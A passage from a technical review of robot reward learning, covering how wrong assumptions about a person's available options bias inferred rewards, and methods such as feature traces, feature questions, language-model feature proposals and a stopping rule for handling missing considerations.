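The random sets don't represent how people overlook options, so Freedman and colleagues added a fifth world with a more realistic bias. The simulated person thinks "goal" means the place where a path should end, so she considers only paths that end there. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several and assumes that she also considered a path that avoids lava but doesn't end at the goal. The best path she considers is long and crosses lava, so the robot infers badly wrong weights, with a regret of 0.666. Its belief is also less certain than it should be, so wrong beliefs aren't always overconfident.

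### When the errors cancel out

The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images. Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Let R(C, c) be the true reward the robot earns if it treats the demonstration c as a choice from the set C. If the person's real set is X and the robot assumes Y, then

Regret(X, Y) = R(X, c) − R(Y, c)

If we swap the sets and the person still demonstrates c, the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c), which is the same number with the opposite sign, so the average regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. The same argument applies to the change in confidence.

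The theorem requires that the robot be as likely to assume Y when the truth is X as to assume X when the truth is Y. It also requires that the person make the same choice from either set. The A1 and A2 rows of the first table satisfy this second condition because the person picks 1 from both sets. A person with θ = −1 would violate it, since she would pick 0 from the smaller set and −1 from the larger one.

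Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people can do anything physically possible. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the assumption violates its first condition. The robot's set of options is too large for some people and never too small, so its errors can't cancel out.

### Which errors a robot could notice

If the person does something outside the assumed set, the robot has observed an event that has zero probability under its model. Freedman and colleagues say the robot should then fall back on a safe default behaviour, and they leave such cases out of their five classes.

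When her choice is in the set of options the robot assumes she had, poor fit does not reliably reveal that the set is wrong. In the B2 row of the first table, x = 1 is the middle option of three, and neither candidate predicts that she would choose it. The best-fitting beta is zero, so a robot that infers beta would notice a problem. In the B3 row, which belongs to the class with the worst consequences, the robot would not notice a problem, because a θ of −1 explains the choice perfectly and the best-fitting beta is as high as the robot allows.

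Sometimes the inferred reward clearly fails to reproduce the observed behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated drivers with limited attention and gave 100 of their trajectories to a learner that assumed full attention. The reward it inferred produced noisier driving that sometimes failed to reach the destination and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the simulated drivers had visited about equally often. In this scenario, comparing the resulting driving with the original trajectories would have exposed the mistaken assumption.

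### Assuming that people can do less

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, studied people who cannot show a robot what they want. In one example, someone uses a joystick to teach an assistive arm to carry coffee. She wants the cup upright, but the arm is so hard to control that even her best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. A robot that assumes she could have demonstrated anything infers that she wants to spill, because most of the alternatives would have spilled less.

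Suppose, with invented numbers, that beta is 5 and the robot starts with even odds between two opposite rewards. One equals the fraction spilled, and the other, the upright reward, equals minus that fraction. If the robot compares her demonstration with every spill from 0% to 100% in equal steps, it gives the upright reward a probability of 8%. If it compares the demonstration only with spilling the whole cup, the probability is 78%.

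Jonnavittula and Losey analyse an idealised case in which the person is perfectly rational, her demonstration is always in the assumed set, and no two paths have the same reward. Each candidate then gives her demonstration a probability of 1 if it is the best path in the assumed set and 0 if it isn't. They draw three conclusions:

1. A robot that overestimates her options becomes more certain than one that knows them, and a robot that underestimates them stays less certain.
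2. In the worst case, overestimating makes the robot certain of a wrong reward.
3. In the worst case, underestimating leaves it with its prior. This happens when the assumed set contains only her demonstration, which is then the best path under every candidate.

(The first conclusion, as a claim about entropy, needs something like equal priors. If a robot starts with 90% on one candidate and her choice rules that candidate out, its uncertainty can rise.)

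Jonnavittula and Losey prove that a robot would take too long if it tried to avoid guessing by waiting for the person to demonstrate everything she can do, because she tries to give good demonstrations and rarely shows her bad options. If she can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and her beta is 5, the chance that she flips it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Their algorithm builds the set from her demonstrations instead:

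1. Start with the paths she actually demonstrated.
2. Add noisy versions of each, as if she had made small slips with the joystick.
3. Add paths that stay close to each demonstration but need fewer joystick commands.
4. Add paths that stay close to each demonstration but need fewer changes of command.
5. Update the belief about her reward by Bayes' rule, treating this collection as her choice set.

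The added paths are similar to what she did or simpler. If most of them spill more coffee than her demonstration, the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

The researchers tested the algorithm on four tasks in which a simulated person had limited abilities. In one task the person could see only part of a field of lava, in two the person could not change commands quickly, and in the last the person had to steer three cars but could control only one at a time. The algorithm recovered what the simulated people wanted from their imperfect demonstrations for a range of beta values. A standard Bayesian learner that assumed the people had no such limits was overconfident, as the analysis predicted.

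Ten students then taught a real seven-joint arm using a joystick with two degrees of freedom. They had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion, and carry coffee when moving the arm also tilted the cup. The algorithm estimated the reward weights more accurately and had lower regret than the standard learner. It also did better than a version that added only the noisy paths. Participants rated it higher than both (p < 0.01).

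The researchers made every task too hard to demonstrate properly, so they tested the algorithm where underestimating people should help most. They didn't test it with skilled users who could show exactly what they wanted. Such a user might deliberately carry the cup 30 centimetres from a laptop because a wider detour isn't worth the time. If all the added paths passed closer to the laptop, the robot could conclude that the user wanted the cup much further away.

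### A larger or a smaller assumed set

Freedman and colleagues advise designers to err towards assuming a large set of options, while Jonnavittula and Losey advise assuming a small one. In Freedman and colleagues' gridworlds, the robot was usually too confident when the assumed set was too small and not confident enough when it was too large. Jonnavittula and Losey report the opposite effects.

The example with θ and x shows that either effect is possible. When the real options are 1 and 0, a choice of 1 gives a belief of 0.73 that θ is +1. Adding −1 to the assumed set raises this belief to 0.88, because the person seems to have avoided something worse. Adding a second option with x = 1 instead lowers it to 0.67, because someone with θ = +1 would split her choices between two equally good options, which makes choosing either one weaker evidence for +1. Adding any option raises the belief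 if its x is below 0.5 and lowers it if its x is above 0.5.

Jonnavittula and Losey's assumptions exclude the second case. They don't allow two paths to have the same reward. When beta is infinite, each choice imposes a strict constraint that no other option in the set was better. A larger set adds constraints, which can rule out candidates but can't restore them.

A finite beta can reverse the effect even without ties. Suppose the person picks the first of two paths. Under candidate 1, these paths are worth 2 and 0, and under candidate 2 they are worth 2 and 1.9. The robot wrongly adds a third path, worth 1.9 under candidate 1 and 2.1 under candidate 2.

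| Beta | Belief in candidate 1 with two paths | With the third path added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Adding the third path makes the robot slightly less confident at a beta of 1, but at a beta of 50 it makes the robot almost certain, because that path would have been a better choice under candidate 2. If candidate 2 is the true reward and she couldn't take the third path, the robot is almost certain of the wrong reward.

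Freedman and colleagues don't report their value of beta. Their choice sets contain only paths that are optimal under some candidate reward, so many of the added paths may be nearly as good as the chosen one. This similarity and the value of beta could explain why larger sets reduced confidence in their experiments, but nobody has rerun the gridworlds with different betas.

The Boltzmann formula also causes part of the effect. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, showed people a grid with one good path to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that the share choosing left would fall to 23%, but it fell only to 41%. People seem to treat near-copies almost as one option. A model that treated them this way would keep the belief at 0.73 when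 the robot added the second x = 1.

The formula's sensitivity to similar paths can make reward inference inconsistent even when the robot is right about a person's abilities. The robot can't list every path, so it compares the person's demonstration with a sample of paths. Bobu and colleagues tested this by inferring rewards from single demonstrations near a laptop. With samples of up to 100 paths, the standard formula's results varied noticeably more from sample to sample than their model's did. The difference disappeared with 300 paths.

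The conflicting advice depends more on who the robot is learning from. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot assume a large set of options because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But if that set contains all the person's actual options and the best path overall isn't one she had, the error is B2. The coffee example is in B2, as is the case of the person who considers only paths ending at the goal.

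A small set can also prevent B3 if the person could have chosen everything in it, because it then contains no better option that she lacked. In Freedman and colleagues' results, a robot with such a set has a mean regret of 0.04. A robot whose set is too large has a mean regret of −0.04 if the person had the best option (A2) and 0.23 if she didn't. With 24 results per class, the standard error is about 0.1, so the benefit in A2 is indistinguishable from zero. Based on these results, a small set is better for people with limited abilities, and there is no clear difference for everyone else.

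### Small sets and imperfect choices

The case for small sets is weaker when people make mistakes. Suppose a person with θ = −1 and a beta of 1 chooses repeatedly from 1, 0 and −1. She picks −1 about two thirds of the time. After each choice, the robot compares it only with the next lower option, which it treats as simpler. When she picks −1, there is no lower option, so the robot learns nothing. When she picks 0 or 1 by mistake, she appears to prefer a higher x, and the odds in favour of θ = +1 rise by a factor of 2.7. After 30 choices, about ten of them mistakes, the odds favour θ = +1 by around 22,000 to 1, even though every set the robot assumed was a subset of her real options.

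Economists have studied the same problem in consumer choice. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, explain that the standard model, which has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, gives biased estimates if it includes products a consumer couldn't choose. In their simulations, the true sensitivity to a product's attribute was 2, and the model assumed that everyone could choose from five products. The average estimate was 0.72 too low when half the consumers were missing one product at random, and 1.14 too low when 30% had only two of the five.

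The survey also said that using any subset of the real options avoids the bias. *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (Guevara, 2022) showed that this is wrong in general. According to a 1978 result by Daniel McFadden, the model needs a correction for how the researcher selected the subset. The correction cancels out only if the researcher would have been equally likely to select that subset whichever of its members the person had chosen. The robot in the example violates this condition, since it compares 0 with −1 after a choice of 0 but never after a choice of −1. With the correction, it would learn nothing from her mistakes, rather than the wrong thing.

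Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, accepted the point and proposed stricter subsets, though the original ones had caused no noticeable bias in their simulations. In their data on chocolate purchases, the average price coefficient was −1.740 when they assumed people chose from the complete range of products, and −0.775 when they assumed each person chose only from products they had bought before. We don't know the true value, but changing only the assumed options cut the estimated effect of price by more than half.

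Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm probably violates McFadden's condition too. It generates simpler paths from each demonstration, but it would not usually generate the original demonstration from one of those simpler paths. Their tests didn't measure whether this biases the result for people who make frequent mistakes.

### Learning which options a person had

A robot could infer the person's options along with the reward, instead of choosing between a large and a small set. For example, it could average over every set of options the person might have had, weighting each by its probability. With ten products, 512 sets contain the one the person bought, and each additional product doubles that number. A robot arm has thousands of possible paths, so averaging over sets of paths would require strong assumptions about which sets are plausible.

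The robot also needs evidence that separates ability or attention from preference. The shopper's purchases alone can't show whether she dislikes the cheap peanuts or hasn't seen them. Moving the cheap pack to eye level would help, because its position affects whether she notices it but not how much she values it. Advertising is less informative, since it may change both.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) assumes only that each person had at least a certain number of options, which is known and greater than one. If that number is two, for instance, someone who always takes her best available option never picks the worst product on the market. The assumption narrows down her preferences but doesn't give one exact estimate of them.

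In robotics and AI, *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) treats each possible set of abilities as a hypothesis and updates its probability from demonstrations. The demonstrations show two agents working together, so how one adjusts to the other's limits is also evidence. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) infers both a person's reward and the simplified picture of the task they plan with. The shopper's simplified picture could be a shelf with one pack on it.

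In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) instead let the designer decide how far to trust a demonstration. Their robot learns how to act without inferring a reward, and may replace each demonstrated action with any action within a set distance of it. They recommend a small distance for experts and a larger one for beginners, because a larger distance gives simpler behaviour that may depart further from what the person did. The designer therefore has to know how skilled the user is. The method also assumes that everyone is teaching the same task.

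No study has compared large, small and inferred choice sets on the same people, including some who can demonstrate what they want and some who can't. The experiments by Freedman and colleagues and by Jonnavittula and Losey also don't test a wrong choice set combined with a missing reward. That combination could make the missing reward harder to detect. If someone carries a cup high to keep it away from her face, a robot whose reward hypotheses leave out her face, but which allows for limited abilities, may infer that she couldn't hold the cup any lower.

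## Adding the missing consideration and asking about it

A robot that discards or discounts input it can't explain avoids learning something false, but it still carries the cup past the person's face. Bobu and Peng describe another option in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, where the robot stops and has the person teach it the features it is missing. They argue that demonstrations teach these poorly because they show how to do a task and only indirectly show which aspects matter.

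### Teaching a new feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* introduced a type of input for this purpose, the feature trace. The person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, she starts with the cup above the laptop and draws it away until she is comfortable with the distance. When a push gives a low beta, the method has four steps:

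1. The robot asks her for a set number of traces.
2. It trains a small neural network on the traces, which turns its raw measurements into a value for the new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then goes back to the unexplained push and uses it to update the weights.
4. It plans a new path.

The network learns from the order of the positions in a trace. If s comes before s′, the feature φ should be higher at s, and the model gives that ordering the probability

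exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the Boltzmann formula with feature values in place of rewards. Traces in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* average 31 positions, and a trace of that length contains 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 pairs, plus 90 more that train the network to treat all starting points as equal and all end points as equal.

An expert taught six features to a real seven-joint arm. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and distance from the laptop, but a feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more. The researchers then removed features, including distance from the person, from the robot's list one at a time. They compared the method with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations, and gave it the known features and more data points. The reward learned through traces was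 closer to the true one at every amount of data (p < 0.0001).

Twelve people with technical backgrounds also taught features in a simulator by dragging the arm with a mouse. Adding one of their features to a list of known ones still gave a better reward than the network trained on expert demonstrations. When the whole reward was built from novices' features, the advantage was no longer reliable. Traces therefore seem most useful for adding a single missing feature to a list that is otherwise good.

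The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether someone who has just pushed the robot's arm can work out what bothered them and demonstrate it. Something as abstract as comfort might be hard to demonstrate. The network also learned poorly from positions and orientations together, so the researchers trained it on whichever kind suited the feature, which a robot in a home wouldn't know in advance. The robot asks for traces only when beta is low, so it never asks if the laptop feature happens to explain the push.

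### Asking which feature mattered

A person who can't easily demonstrate a feature may still be able to point to it. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had a robot ask which of two trajectories a person preferred, and then which feature was most responsible for her preference. They model the second answer as

P(f | θ) = exp(β · θ_f · |ΔΦ_f|) / Σ exp(β · θ_i · |ΔΦ_i|)

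where ΔΦ_f is the difference between the trajectories on feature f, and the sum runs over all the robot's features.

Suppose path A is better than path B by 1 on both the table and laptop features. One candidate gives these features weights of 3 and 1, and the other gives them weights of 1 and 3. Both candidates score A 4 higher than B, so the robot can't use her preference for A to tell which candidate is right. With beta at 1, the first candidate predicts that she will name the table with probability 0.88, and the second with probability 0.12. If she names it, the odds in favour of the first candidate rise by a factor of 7.4.

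In simulations with seven driving features and up to 40 questions, the extra answers led to a more accurate reward and significantly lower regret. In a small pilot, people also compared trajectories more reliably when they answered the feature question too, with an estimated beta of 5.65, against 1.6 without it. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their method picks trajectories that differ on only a few features.

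The person can name only features on the robot's list, or say "I don't know". If two paths differ only in how close they come to her face, she can't give the true reason for her choice. The robot then ignores the feature answer and uses only the comparison, but every candidate objective had predicted that she was equally likely to choose either path.

The "I don't know" option also makes the robot less likely to ask such a question. Basu and colleagues choose questions by the volume of hypotheses they expect an answer to remove, which works out as

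Σ P(a) · (1 − P(a))

where P(a) is the robot's probability for each answer a. Unlike expected information gain, this score is highest when all answers are equally likely. With the table and laptop as the only features, the near-or-far question scores 0.75 and the question about A and B scores 0.52. Once the robot expects "I don't know" for the near-or-far question, that score falls to 0.50, and it asks about A and B instead.

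A designer could add "something else" to the possible answers. The robot could take that reply to mean its list is incomplete and ask for feature traces, without needing to predict what the person had in mind.

### Repairing features that people taught badly

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues sort the robot's features into well-taught, underspecified (neglected in the demonstrations) and irrelevant ones. After ten demonstrations, the robot's reshaped prior is

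P(w) ∝ exp(−½ (w − μ)ᵀ Λ (w − μ))

where w is the list of weights, μ their expected values and Λ their precision, which is high when the robot is confident. For well-taught features, μ and Λ come from the demonstrations. For underspecified features, Λ is zero, so the prior is flat. For irrelevant features, μ is zero and Λ depends on how consistently the language model calls the feature irrelevant. If nine out of ten queries to the model say that the apple is irrelevant, the precision for the apple's weight is 90% of the typical value for a well-taught feature.

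The largest improvement over standard active learning was 30.8%, after four questions. In that scene, a robot carried a utensil, and the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at the person. Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the average improvement was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it. It then assumes her answer depends on that feature alone. In simulations with one neglected feature, these explanations helped at first, but the reward later declined. The robot kept learning about the neglected feature without learning how to balance it against the others.

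Twelve people tested the reshaped prior and the explanations, separately and together, in a simulated coffee-carrying task. After ten questions, the prior and the explanations had each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and the combination worked best. Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not clearly prefer them overall. The researchers simulated the initial demonstrations and gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so the study tested the questions but not the diagnosis behind them.

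The method takes its feature list as given, so it can correct poor teaching of a known feature but can't add a missing one. If distance to the person were missing, an explanation could even make the error worse. For example, if the robot asked her to focus on the laptop but she picked the path that stayed further from her face, the robot would attribute her whole choice to the laptop.

The language model's filter can also come close to omitting a relevant feature. The model is instructed to mark a feature relevant only if a typical person would expect clear harm from ignoring it, and irrelevant when in doubt. This disadvantages people with unusual preferences.

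### Features proposed by language models

Language models can also propose features that aren't on the list. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model receives a demonstration and the robot's current estimate of the reward, names a feature that could be missing, and writes code to compute it. The robot then adds the feature to its list. If several features are missing, the process repeats. The proposals rely on the model's common sense about what usually matters, such as the right height for watering a plant.

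In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the person says what is wrong. The paper's method, FLEX, makes up to three edits to the robot's features in response to a complaint such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" If the language model judges that the existing features don't capture the complaint, FLEX adds one for the laptop. It may then broaden that feature to cover all electronics, and remove features that the model judges irrelevant. FLEX uses demonstrations only to set the weights.

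The researchers tested seven combinations of faults in small grid worlds, scoring each path from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. The earlier method, which can only add features, scored 1.00 when a missing feature was the only fault, so adding the feature was enough in that case. It scored 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow, and 0.77 when the robot needed both a new feature and a broader one. Overall, FLEX earned consistently higher rewards than the alternatives, in tests that also included a simulated arm and a real robot with people's own wording.

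These proposals included considerations missing from the robot's list. But in the grid worlds, the researchers had fixed the true reward in advance and removed the features from the list themselves, and the corrections indicated what was missing. The language model translated a complaint into code, which is easier than discovering a concern that nobody had mentioned. Broadening goes a little further, since a complaint about a laptop can make the robot avoid phones and calculators too. That may be wrong if the person cares about the laptop only because her work is on it. Removing features could drop something she still cares about but didn't mention in her latest complaint.

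The experiments used GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026, so they probably understate how well a language model can now propose features. A current model might also write the library of possible changes that Ma and colleagues' class-revision test needs. FLEX itself relies on the language model to judge whether the list of features is sufficient, with no limit on false alarms.

FLEX also assumes that the person can see what is wrong by watching the robot. A study by Merker and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Twelve people gave a real robot arm new demonstrations to correct a neglected feature. When the robot named the feature, their demonstrations improved the learned reward. When it only showed them its faulty movement, they did no better than people with no guidance, although the researchers had told everyone all four objectives.

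*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to identify, from a person's instruction, which of the robot's existing measurements matter. It can't add a measurement that the robot lacks. In tests with 242 simulated preferences, which included distance from the person's face, it did at least as well as a reward model that received the instruction directly.

### Stopping when no policy fits the expert

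If nobody can supply the missing feature, the robot can stop before it does harm. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that copies an expert's actions without inferring a reward. The learner chooses among policies, which are rules for picking an action in each situation. It has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a familiar setting, but in a new setting it has recordings of only the situations. It follows one policy, compares it with a few others, called validators, and stops or hands over control at the first disagreement.

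The expert's own policy may not be among the candidates. Let Δ be the probability that the best available policy departs from the expert's at least once during a task, in whichever setting is worse. With K validators, a matching penalty for validators that depart from the expert in the familiar setting, and unlimited data, Goel and colleagues prove an upper limit of

(K + 1)Δ + 1/K

The limit applies both to the probability of stopping in the familiar setting and to the extra cost before stopping in the new one, measured as a fraction of the largest possible cost. Adding validators increases the limit's first term and reduces its second. If Δ is 1%, ten validators give a limit of 0.21, but if Δ is 25%, even the best number of validators gives 1.25, which guarantees nothing.

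The result covers a finite set of deterministic policies and a deterministic expert, and it holds on average over a random choice of validators. The best K depends on Δ, which the learner doesn't know. Goel and colleagues leave efficient validator selection to future work. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the robot stops, for instance if it stops with the cup directly above a laptop.

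The rule can fail if all the policies omit the same consideration. If none of them accounts for where the person is sitting, they may all agree on the path past her face, so the robot continues. Δ is then large and the guarantee is vacuous. The rule protects against an expert slightly outside the candidate set if the candidates disagree where it matters.

In a test with a simulated lunar lander, the learner trained without wind, then flew in wind. With three validators and a suitable threshold, it rarely stopped in calm conditions and often handed over control in wind, which kept its penalties below those of a learner that never stopped. The researchers chose the validators with a heuristic and varied the weather, so the test doesn't measure how well the rule works when the expert is far outside the candidate set.

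### What each approach needs

| Approach | What it assumes about the omission | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Poor fit reveals it, she can demonstrate it, and the robot's measurements capture it | Corrects the robot, then gives about four to ten traces for a simple feature |
| Feature questions | The feature is already on the list | Answers two questions about each pair of trajectories |
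| Reshaped prior | The feature is on the list but poorly taught | Gives about ten demonstrations, then answers five to ten comparisons |
| Language-model proposals | She can describe it, or common sense suggests it | Comments on what the robot did and gives demonstrations |
| Stopping rule | Some available policy nearly always acts as the expert does | Provides recordings in both settings and takes over when the robot stops |

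Only feature traces and language-model proposals can add a missing feature to the robot's list. Describing a feature takes a person less effort than guiding the robot's arm, but the robot must be able to compute that feature from its measurements. Traces suit a preference that she can show more easily than put into words, such as keeping the cup further away when it is in front of her than when it is at her side.

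Comparisons are physically easier than demonstrations. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the physical demand of answering Merker and colleagues' questions at 3.8, while a separate group rated giving corrective demonstrations at 31.7. Overall workload did not differ significantly. For a true omission, however, the easier questions help little, because the robot can't learn from the answers which feature to add.
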